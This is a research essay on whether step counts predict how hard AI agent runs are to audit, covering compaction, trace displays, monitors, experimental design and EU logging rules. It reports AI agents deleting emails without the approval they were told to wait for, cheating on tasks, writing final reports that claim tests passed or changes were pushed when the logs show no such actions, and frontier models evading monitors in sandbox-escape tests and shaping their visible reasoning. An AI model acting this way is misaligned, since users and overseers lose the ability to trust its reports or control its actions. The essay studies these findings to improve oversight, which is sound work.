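A short enough summary has to lose information. Suppose an agent must store the results of n coin tosses in b bits. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences but only 2ᵇ possible summaries, so if n is larger than b, at least two sequences share a summary, and nobody can tell from that summary which one occurred. *You don't need long context* (2026) uses coin tosses to make this point about agents, and adds that summarising a history that already contains a summary loses even more.

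Ordinary text is repetitive, so a good summary can be much shorter and still keep what matters. But the summariser has to guess what the agent will need later and what an auditor will ask, usually later still. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that a model's judgment when it summarises may not match what the agent later needs.

Compaction replaces an agent's long history with a summary so that the agent can keep working. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user merely told it to continue, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions. The summary had omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. In broader tests, summarisers kept an average of 17% of the instructions the researchers had inserted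 into long histories.

Summaries also drop some kinds of instructions more often than others. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An approval rule like the shop's is closer to the last two groups. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summary keeps what an agent needs to continue, and an agent can continue without a rule against something.

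In a separate test, agents had three rules against cheating. On average, 0.92 of the three were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth. Losing the rules didn't explain the cheating, which began before the first compaction. Compaction had little effect on the task scores of two of the models, so a developer who looked only at scores wouldn't notice the missing rules.

Lost information can also make a run longer. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) reports that when compaction loses information or progress, agents often repeat work until they exhaust their budget. A high step count may therefore result from one bad summary.

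Storing the text before and after each summary lets a reviewer find the loss by comparing the two, although the agent still has to work without the missing clause. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, automated tracing also succeeded less often without this comparison. Hirsch and colleagues automated a similar check that compares each agent's output with its own input. Its verdicts matched human annotators' for 76% of 50 sentences.

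Salle and colleagues tried saving the complete history to a file before each compaction. This didn't improve task scores, and one model did worse, so developers have little reason to do it for performance. An auditor would still want that file, preferably stored where the agent can't edit it.

### The same eight steps in two orders

In the original refund run, the summary comes before the decision and omits the rule that a manager must approve late refunds. Now suppose the shop hands the case to the second model with the full policy passages. That model decides to refund the $60, and the pipeline then writes a summary for whichever model handles the customer's next message. The payment and the email follow.

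Each run is an unbranched chain of eight steps, including three tool calls, two retrievals, one handoff and one summary. The longest path is therefore 8 and the cyclomatic number is 1. The table shows what a reviewer can establish with and without the text of the early summary, assuming the trace keeps the results of all lookups.

| Question | Summary first, text not stored | Summary first, text stored | Policy read in full |
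|---|---|---|---|
| Did the policy require approval? | yes | yes | yes |
| Did the deciding model receive that rule? | cannot tell | no | yes |
| Which step went wrong? | the summary or the decision | the summary | the decision |
| Can someone rerun the decision on the same input? | no | yes | yes |
| Did a manager approve? | cannot tell | cannot tell | cannot tell |

In the last column, the reviewer can rebuild the second model's input from the customer's message and the stored lookups, because ordinary code passed them on unchanged. In the first column, the input was a summary that no longer exists, and running the summariser again might produce a different one. The later summary in the full-policy run may also omit the rule, but it was written after the decision, so it can't have influenced it.

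Even if the trace includes the full policy, it doesn't show whether the rule affected the model's decision. The reviewer could test this using Abbas and colleagues' method, by changing "30 days" to "60 days" in the stored passages and rerunning the decision several times. If the model approves the refund just as often either way, the time limit probably had no effect.

### Could weights fix the count?

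An obvious repair is to give each type of step its own weight:

W = w₁ × tool calls + w₂ × retrievals + w₃ × handoffs + w₄ × summaries

The weights need to be defined before they are assigned. They could represent the minutes a reviewer needs per step, the chance that a step loses something the reviewer will need, or the chance that it causes a failure. These definitions would produce different weights. For example, a payment may take seconds to check and still be the most damaging step in the run.

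No choice of weights can distinguish the two refund runs, because W depends only on the totals, which are the same for both. A weighted sum also gives every step of a type the same weight, but in the anti-cheating test, the first summary lost 0.92 rules and the next nine together lost about one more. Models that compacted often are probably overrepresented among the later summaries, so this pattern may partly reflect differences between models. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked an average of 0.51 of the three rules, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73.

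Nobody appears to have estimated such weights for auditing. The nearest figures come from Hirsch and colleagues, who measured how often each part of three research systems made a mistake, such as stating something its input didn't support or losing a citation.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
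| Summary of all pages from a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Final report by the main agent | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The first four rows would all count as context transformations, yet their rates range from under 1% to over 70%. The number of documents combined and the strength of the model both seem to matter a great deal, though the study didn't vary either one separately.

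These rates also don't show where the errors in a finished report come from. AI-Q's research notes had more than twice the mistake rate of its main agent, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the main agent. Many notes never reach the report, and the tracing method works backward and stops at the first agent found to have made a mistake, which biases it toward blaming the last agent.

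Counting only certain rewriting steps might be more useful than a weighted count. A step would count if it came between a piece of evidence and the action that depended on it, and if its original or rewritten text is missing from the trace. The refund run with the unstored early summary scores 1, and the other two versions score 0. Computing this count requires knowing which steps relied on which, and nobody has tested whether it predicts how well people review real runs.

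## What besides length decides how well people and monitors review a run?

If people review a run better in one format than in another, then how hard it is to review depends on more than its counts, which are the same in every format. Counts might still be useful for comparing runs shown in the same format. Several research groups have compared formats, mostly to test whether a display they had built was better than an ordinary log.

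### The same runs in a different display

Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) made the cleanest comparison in *From Watching to Steering*. They wrote one multiple-choice question about each of ten excerpts from real coding sessions, asking what the agent had done, where it went wrong or why. Each of the 20 participants saw half of the excerpts in the coding program's ordinary text log and half in VibeTrace, the researchers' own display, which draws the steps as a branching diagram. Every excerpt was shown in both formats, to different participants. With the diagram, participants answered more questions correctly in less than half the time.

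*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain with eight participants. Each answered 14 or 15 questions about one run using the researchers' display, and about as many about another run using the agent's standard dashboard. One person scored only 50% with the dashboard, and without that score the dashboard's average would have been about 84% instead of 80%. Participants also received hints about where to find the relevant information, so the experiment hardly tested searching, which is probably the part of the work that grows most as runs get longer.

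Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, split 12 participants into a group that used a debugger, which summarises each step in a sentence and keeps the full text available, and a group that read raw logs in a code editor. Both groups had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which a coding agent got stuck repeating an edit, then 12 minutes for each of two runs that had failed because of a bug in the software around the model.

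Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested automatically generated reports on ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs, who had to identify why a coding agent had failed. The reports contained a diagram of the run, a diagnosis and suggested fixes.

| Study | Participants | Correct, ordinary log or display | Correct, new display | Time, ordinary and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
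| Yan and colleagues | 20 | 76% | 95% | 99.7 and 44.0 seconds per question |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | 80% | 93% | 145 and 90 seconds per question |
| Hutter and Pradel, questions about a run | 12 | 64% | 67% | limit of 25 minutes |
| Hutter and Pradel, finding bugs | 11 | 2 of 12 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts | limit of 12 minutes |
| Joshi, developers | 10 | 42% | 89% | 8.4 and 3.0 minutes |
| Joshi, others | 10 | 18% | 76% | 12.8 and 4.2 minutes |

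All of these results favor the new display, but every team was testing its own tool, and at least three of the four also wrote the questions. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) report another favorable result in *XAGEN*, from eight people at their own organisation, but they collected only ratings and did not measure time or accuracy.

The largest gains in the table are also the least reliable. Joshi's reports include a root cause, so participants could do well by repeating it. Each participant also saw a different failure in each format. The paper is also inconsistent, since its table attributes one of 32 failures to bad planning and its text gives 43.8%. The developers reached 68% with the raw trace and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, so more than half of the improvement didn't require the special tool.

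In one of the two runs used to test bug finding, a tool call returned a success message although the software never applied the agent's change to the code. The debugger stores the state of the code during the run, so its users could see that nothing had changed. Readers of the raw logs had little more than the false success message. The improvement in bug finding therefore came partly from a more complete record and only partly from a better layout. Hutter and Pradel describe the advantage as statistically significant for both bugs, but for each bug, three of five debugger users succeeded, compared with one of six log readers. If the debugger made no difference, a result at least that favorable to it would still occur about one time in five.

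These experiments are good enough evidence that the display matters, but none deliberately varied the length of the runs, so they can't show whether a better display helps more or less as runs grow. Yan and colleagues used excerpts rather than whole sessions, and a diagram of three thousand steps could be as tiring to read as the log it replaces.

### More confidence, but no more errors caught

Most of those questions were about what an agent had done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether people could tell if the agent's final answer was right, which is closer to an auditor's verdict. The researchers ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and lists its steps beside screenshots. Several of the researchers had helped build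 it.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most commonly, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed. Participants complained that the list of steps was long and repetitive, but they could easily have overlooked the estimate in a much shorter list, because it looked like any other step.

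The second study compared three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the written explanation and 65% with the checklist. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Each kind of summary was tested on a different three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

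The flowchart, which shows roughly what structural counts measure, did worst here, even though VibeTrace's diagram had helped so much. The difference probably comes from the questions reviewers were asked. A diagram makes it easy to find a step that failed, but a step that ran normally and used the wrong price looks fine in a diagram.

In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary interface with a new one that combined the checklist with the full trace. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, half of them wrong. The first two rows below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

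| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per verdict | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

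The new interface helped people find errors somewhat faster, but they found no more of them. The biggest change was that people felt more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. With the ordinary interface, participants who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than those who accepted a right one, so a company could have sent the hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. That difference disappeared with the new interface. These averages come from only 11 wrong acceptances per interface, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes zero, so the finding needs repeating.

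The way the researchers prepared the interface may explain the false confidence. They added the highlights and tick marks by hand, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick beside that requirement, so reviewers saw the mistake again as what looked like confirmation.

Participants in these studies also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it had ignored and what it had looked for without success. A step count doesn't capture this. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests automated monitors on the related task of finding consequential choices that an agent never pointed out to the user, along with the evidence for them. These choices include assumptions like the estimated ticket price.

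### What developers read in practice

People in an experiment know that their job is to review, but at work they also decide how much to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and they mostly skimmed its log if they looked at it.

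Reviewing the finished work was more common, but many developers relied on shortcuts. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of its actions, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. How much they read depended heavily on the stakes. One developer approved every line of code that other people's systems relied on, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

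Well before any review, the developers split large tasks into small ones, partly to make the results easier to check, and several took an unusually long run or conversation as a sign that something had gone wrong. This makes workplace data awkward for testing a structural count, because long runs may be harder to check, but they may also be the ones that someone was already worried about or that nobody had split up.

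The interviews are more than a year old, and agents now take on much longer tasks. But Yan and colleagues' more recent interviews with 12 regular users of coding agents had similar results. Most reviewed a run only after it finished, though some followed the intermediate steps of risky or ambiguous tasks. The users also doubted agents' summaries of their own work, because these often describe actions without giving evidence for them.

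### Agents' reports on their own runs

Those doubts seem justified. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with logs of their actions, using 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session.

This figure isn't alarming in itself, because no useful report could mention everything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model only the report and had it list the types of action the agent must have taken. Its lists scored an average of 0.20 on F1, a measure of how well two lists match, where 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log, though no human readers took part. But even a list of seven correct actions can score only 2 × 7 / (7 + 59) = 0.21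 against a log of 59, so the low score may mostly reflect how short the reports are.

The claims without any matching action are more troubling. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files. Another reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no such command. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They chose the claims to cover different categories, so the share without support isn't a general error rate.

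A language model had judged the same 99 claims and found support for 66 of them, including 37 that the hand check rejected. A company that used such a model to check its agents' reports would probably accept many false claims. This leniency does not depend on the number of steps in the run.

The study also compared the reports with the agents' earlier plans. On average, agents dropped 28% of their planned steps. The further a run departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (rank correlation 0.55). The correlation hardly changed when the researchers controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report. Some of it may still come from the method, because the comparison uses only six broad types of action and both measures depend on the log.

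If the association is real, the developers' habit of trusting the plan is riskiest when an agent has abandoned it. The plan and the report would then agree, and a reviewer who read both without opening the log might take this as confirmation that the agent had followed the plan.

### The same failures with a fuller record

The experiments with people mostly changed the display, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changed how much of the record was available. The researchers collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had an AI agent search each trace for the component and step responsible for the failure. They then removed parts of the record and repeated the test.

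| Record available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the system's design and settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Every row covers the same runs with the same number of steps. The full record contains the most text and gave the best results. This qualifies the earlier finding that models locate failures more accurately when they have less to read at once. Cutting repetitive text may help, but cutting the inputs that a step relied on clearly hurts.

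Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative improvement in finding the right step. That is about 13 percentage points, far less than Shah and Kathrotia achieved with planted faults. The failures in Chen's study arose naturally, so the smaller gain is probably closer to what a company could expect. Allowing the program to rerun the agents from a suspected step raised the share of steps correctly identified only to 33%.

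The position of the mistake also mattered, at least in runs by Magentic-One. The method found 8% of the failures that began in the first third of the run, 19% of those in the middle third and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake often shows no effect until much later.

### The limit set by the record

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how far missing information limits a monitor's accuracy. Suppose a monitor has to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones. Let D measure how much the records of the two groups differ, from 0 if they look exactly alike to 1 if no record could come from both groups. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, can't be higher than

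(1 + D) / 2

For the refund assistant, suppose the trace records only 40% of managers' approvals, never shows an approval nobody gave, and otherwise looks the same for approved and unapproved refunds. D is then 0.4 and the limit is 70%. A reviewer reaches this limit by rejecting every late refund without a recorded approval, which is correct for all of the unapproved refunds and 40% of the approved ones. Neither a better model nor a shorter trace could improve on this. If the trace had no approval field, D would be 0 and the reviewer could do no better than chance.

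Xu also used artificial conversations of 2 to 64 turns to vary length directly, which hardly anyone else has done. When the record lacked the necessary information, the monitors performed at chance at every length. When they had the information and a rule for using it, two of the seven models got worse as the conversations grew, by up to 39 percentage points, while the other five held steady or improved.

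Accuracy averaged over all seven models declined smoothly with length, but no single model's accuracy did. A maximum number of steps based on that average would be too strict for some monitors and too lenient for others. Xu tested models of the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 64 turns is short by current standards, so today's models may fall into different groups. The mathematically derived limit, however, applies to any reader, including a person.

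### Reasoning that leaves no steps

Counts can also miss work that the model does without writing anything down. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they are getting better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that saw only their actions.

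AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight could degrade as models improve. According to its December findings, no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

Suppose the second model in the refund assistant used to write a page of reasoning before each decision, and the shop replaces it with a newer model that returns only the decision and the draft email. The run still has eight steps and the same graph, and its trace has fewer tokens. By these measures, the new run is at least as easy to review as the old one, but a reviewer can no longer read the model's reasoning to see whether it considered the delivery date.

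## How should a count be tested before anyone relies on it?

A count is worth relying on if reviewers take longer, or make more mistakes, on runs with a higher count than on equally long runs with a lower one. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. The experiments with human reviewers changed how runs were displayed, and most comparisons of automated reviewers used runs that differed in task, length and record. A better experiment would use pairs of runs that differ in one count and as little else as possible.

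### Matched pairs of runs

To test handoffs, researchers could start with a 40-step run in which a single agent processes a loan application. Three times during the run, the agent writes a note and continues from the note alone. In a second version, a new agent takes over from each note. This adds three handoffs but keeps the task and number of steps the same and the text nearly the same. The software stores full inputs and outputs in both versions.

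The researchers would then plant the same fault, such as a note that omits the applicant's existing debts, at the same step of both versions. Some pairs should have no fault, because reviewers who know every run contains one will keep looking until they find something to blame. The faults should vary in kind and position, since a mistake near the end of a run may be much easier to find than one near the start.

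Each reviewer would get some runs with handoffs and some without, in random order, but never both versions of the same run. Random assignment matters because at work the most experienced people may get the hardest runs, which would make those runs look easy to review. Reviewers would say whether the run broke a rule and, if so, which step was responsible. The researchers would record the answer, the time taken and the reviewer's confidence.

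Repeating the experiment with a poorer record, such as one without the text of the notes, could show whether handoffs slow reviewers down only when the record is poor. If so, the company needs better logging rather than fewer handoffs.

### Eight operations, wired two ways

Keeping everything else fixed is difficult. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) uses artificial tasks of eight operations each. Some operations have to wait for others, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. The tasks vary in depth, which is the longest chain of operations that must happen in order, and their operations are connected in one of two ways. At depth 2, for example, one arrangement has four separate pairs. The other has two layers of four, and every operation in the second layer has to wait for the whole first layer.

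| Depth | Wiring | Dependencies | Valid orders | Random order succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | either | 0 | 40,320 | always |
| 2 | four pairs | 4 | 2,520 | 1 time in 16 |
| 2 | two layers of four | 16 | 576 | 1 time in 70 |
| 4 | two chains of four | 6 | 70 | 1 time in 576 |
| 4 | four layers of two | 12 | 16 | 1 time in 2,520 |
| 8 | either | 7 | 1 | 1 time in 40,320 |

The amount of work stays the same, but greater depth allows fewer valid orders, so an apparent effect of depth could come from having fewer orders to choose from. Depth also doesn't determine difficulty. With the same depth and the same eight operations, a program that picks an order at random succeeds more than four times as often with the pairs as with the layers. The cyclomatic number differs too, at 4 for the pairs and 10 for the layers. Researchers who vary one count in agent runs should therefore report how the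 other counts changed, and should use more than one design for each value of the count they vary.

Anand and colleagues measured whether programs could complete a task, not how hard a run is to review, but a review experiment would face several of the same difficulties. Their main study ran 393,216 attempts, but the random program had only 256 independent draws for each combination of depth and wiring, and they reused those draws across the other conditions. With the two layers of four, the random program never succeeded in its 256 draws, although its true chance was 1 in 70 on each draw. There was about a 2.5% chance of that happening. Similarly, we can learn little about traces in general from a thousand readings of the same ten.

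They also gave 256 tasks to a small language model with half a billion parameters. It completed none, so every comparison between easy and hard conditions came out as zero, which is uninformative. A review study needs a pilot to check that its questions are neither too hard nor too easy.

Difficulty also depended on the memory and search tools each program had. One program could remember only two values, and it succeeded about 1% of the time when the task involved eight. It always succeeded when each reply repeated all the current values, even though this made the text longer. Another program checked only one option before guessing, and it nearly always failed when there were four options instead of two. A program with an index of the options was unaffected by the increase. Reviewers in an experiment should therefore have the search tools they would have at work, or a count may look more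 important than it is.

### Separating reviewers, pipelines and length

If 20 people each review ten runs, the researchers have 200 results but not 200 independent ones, because some people are fast and some pipelines are confusing. A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each reviewer and each pipeline an adjustment of its own:

log T = a + b × C + c × log L + u + v + e

T is the review time, C the count, L the length of the trace, u the adjustment for the reviewer, v the adjustment for the pipeline, and e the remaining variation. The main quantity to estimate is b, the effect of the count among runs of equal length. The same formula can predict the log odds of a correct answer instead of review time. The researchers should also let b differ between pipelines, since handoffs might cause problems in one pipeline but not in another.

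The matched pairs estimate b well because length hardly varies within a pair. But a manager deciding which runs to open has runs of all lengths, and wants to know whether using the count works better than using length alone. A second test, on ordinary runs from many pipelines, would answer this. The researchers would set some pipelines aside and fit two models to the rest, one using length alone and the other using length and the count. They would then use both models to predict review times and errors for the pipelines they set aside. The count passes if including it reduces the prediction error by a margin the researchers chose beforehand.

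Holding out random runs instead of whole pipelines would make this test too easy, because the training data would include other runs of the same pipelines. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* tested maintenance metrics on unseen projects, but with only 20 components.

### How many runs

The number of independent cases needed to detect a partial correlation r, after controlling for length, is approximately

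n = (2.80 / artanh r)² + 4

The 2.80 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Artanh is a standard transformation that barely changes small correlations.

| Partial correlation | Share of the remaining variation explained | Independent cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 784 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 195 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 86 |

If the researchers test ten counts and correct for the extra chances of a lucky result, the required sample size rises from 195 to 328. A count that explains only 4% of the variation that length leaves unexplained may be too weak to be useful, even if the effect is real.

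Runs of the same pipeline resemble one another, so the study needs more than 195 runs to get the equivalent of 195 independent cases. With ten runs per pipeline and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the study needs 546 runs from about 55 pipelines. Each additional run of a pipeline adds less information, and at that correlation a pipeline can't contribute more than five independent cases. A study of 30 pipelines would therefore provide at most 150, however many runs it included.

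Having three people review each of the 546 runs would take about 740 hours, assuming each review takes 27 minutes, the average for the experts who labelled the Who&When failures. That is roughly 18 weeks of full-time work for one person, which a large company or research consortium could fund.

Differences in correctness can require even more data. The matched experiment would need about 326 independent verdicts on each version to detect a drop in correct verdicts from 75% to 65%. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 48 verdicts per interface in their final study, so they could easily have missed a difference of that size.

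### What a complexity measure should do

Running this experiment for every proposed count is impractical, but measurement theory can help narrow down the candidates. In 1988 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker published nine properties that a measure of program complexity should have. *A Formal Evaluation of DepDegree Based on Weyuker's Properties* (Beyer and Häring, 2014) explains them and compares six measures.

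Some of the properties are easy to satisfy. For instance, a measure shouldn't give every program the same score, and adding code should never lower the score. Others require the score to depend on how parts of a program interact. Under Property 6, adding the same code to two programs with equal scores must sometimes produce unequal scores. Under Property 7, changing the order of statements must sometimes change the score. Under Property 9, two pieces of code must sometimes score more together than the sum of their separate scores.

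A plain count of statements fails all three of these properties. The cyclomatic number fails them too, along with Property 2, which allows only finitely many programs to share a score. A count of steps in an agent run fails for the same reasons. The refund run, for example, scores eight whether the summary comes before or after the decision.

Briand, Morasca and Basili (1996) would call such a count a measure of size. In their framework, size is never negative, is zero for an empty system, and equals the sum of the sizes of a system's separate parts. Counts of steps, tool calls and handoffs all behave this way, so a rise with run length would be unsurprising. Briand and colleagues also reject searching for correlations without a theory to explain them. An experimenter should therefore explain in advance why handoffs, for example, ought to make a run harder to review.

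Researchers have disputed Weyuker's list of nine properties from the start. Several repeat Horst Zuse's claim that the properties contradict each other, so that no measure could satisfy them all. Beyer and Häring reply that Zuse was probably criticising an earlier, unarchived version of the list, and argue that DepDegree, a count of data dependencies, satisfies all nine.

However, their argument for Property 2 has a gap. A programmer can add any number of lines such as "c = 1" to a program without changing its DepDegree if nothing uses c. A similar count for agents would ignore a hundred searches whose results the agent never used, even though a reviewer might have to look through them.

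Property 8, which says that renaming variables must not change a program's complexity, is also doubtful if the measure is meant to predict reading difficulty. *Complexity constant under variable renaming a modest counter-example* compares a fragment that begins "A = B * C" with one that differs only in its variable names and begins "GrossSale = Units * PricePerUnit". The second is much easier to follow. In a trace, an agent called "refund approver" is likewise easier to follow than one called "Unknown".

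Fenton (1994), in *Software Measurement*, also found a problem with Weyuker's properties and concluded that the search for a general measure of complexity is "doomed to failure". Fenton thought researchers could still define and validate measures of specific attributes. The count of unrecorded rewriting steps in an agent run would be one such measure, and it seems a better candidate for an expensive experiment than a single complexity score for the whole run.

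### McCabe's limit of 10

Software developers turned the cyclomatic number into a rule long before anyone had settled what it measured. When McCabe introduced this count in 1976, he suggested an upper limit of 10 for each module, which he called reasonable but not magical. Programmers had to split or rewrite any module that exceeded it. McCabe made an exception for long lists of independent cases, which can have a high cyclomatic number and still be easy to read.

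The limit then spread through official guidance. A 1996 testing guide from the US standards agency NIST recommended 10, accepted limits of up to 15 for well-run projects, and asked for a written explanation whenever a module went over. NASA set a limit of 15 for safety-critical software, with waivers, and the C++ rules for the F-35 fighter aircraft set a limit of 20. Many code-checking programs can now automatically reject a change that exceeds the team's limit. These different limits suggest that nobody has found a point at which code suddenly becomes dangerous.

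A developer can meet such a limit without making the program simpler. Suppose a function contains 18 decisions and so has a cyclomatic number of 19. Splitting it into two functions with nine decisions each gives two scores of 10, and both pass. The program still contains all 18 decisions, and a reader may now have to jump between two places to follow them. The split is an improvement if the halves do separate jobs, but the scores are the same whether they do or not. It is uncertain how often developers split code merely to satisfy a checker, because few studies have measured it.

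Agent builders would have even more freedom, because they decide what counts as a step. Suppose a company allows at most five steps per run. The developer of the refund assistant could cut its run from eight steps to five by merging the three lookups into one function, "get case file", and the payment and email into another, "resolve case". If "resolve case" doesn't record what it does internally and fails halfway, a reviewer can't tell whether the shop had already paid.

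The limit would also discourage useful steps. Asking a manager for approval and checking that the payment went through each add a step, so a developer who is over the limit might remove both. Counting the calls inside each tool would prevent the first kind of manipulation but not this one.

Any fixed threshold can give developers a reason to lower the metric, including the "complexity gate" that *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* proposes for prompts and code. The correlations in that study come from developers who weren't trying to lower the metrics, so they may not hold once developers have a reason to lower them.

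### Rules about what the record contains

The alternative is to regulate the record itself, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems. These include many that assess people's creditworthiness, so the Act could well cover a bank's loan pipeline. The refund assistant probably isn't high-risk. Under *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use.

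These duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities made the compliance burden heavier than expected. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, shows that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then, and the rest were still in development.

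Once the duties apply, companies that use a high-risk system will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for companies that provide these systems. Both periods must also suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short where disputes arise later.

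Article 12 sets no limit on steps, and the logging duty is the same however long the run is. It lists the fields to record only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The last field is close to the approval field missing from the refund trace. A similar list for payments or loans would give developers much more guidance than a general duty to keep logs.

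*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary event logs won't be enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Such logs typically contain inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what or whether anyone exercised oversight. No court has ruled on this interpretation of the law. The argument fits Nian and colleagues' finding that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check.

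Companies can also meet content rules without making their pipelines auditable. They could store enormous logs that nobody can search, or fill the approval field with a customer's "yes, go ahead". Checking for this takes more work than checking a number. An inspector could pick twenty past actions at random and ask the company to show, from its records, who authorised each action and what information the action was based on. The Auditability Card that Nian and colleagues propose would show beforehand which of these details the records are supposed to contain.

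Adding calls to a trace to answer such questions raises the step count, so a step limit gives companies a reason to remove those calls. Content rules are therefore a better basis for an audit requirement than step limits.

### Counts as cheap warnings

Counts can still help people decide which runs to inspect. A program can compute them for every run in a fraction of a second, without sending private text to another model. An unusual count may be more informative than a high one. If the refund assistant normally takes eight steps and one morning takes eighty, somebody should find out why, even if eighty would be normal for a coding agent.

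As with long code modules, such warnings save time only if the flagged runs contain more faults per hour of reading than other runs. If flagged runs are twice as likely to contain a fault but take twice as long to read, reviewers gain nothing.

A company can test a count by continuing to review some runs at random alongside the flagged ones, and recording the time spent and the faults found in each group. Without the random sample, it would not learn how many faults the flags miss. The choice of which runs to review should also depend on the stakes, because a three-step run that moves a million dollars deserves attention however low its count.
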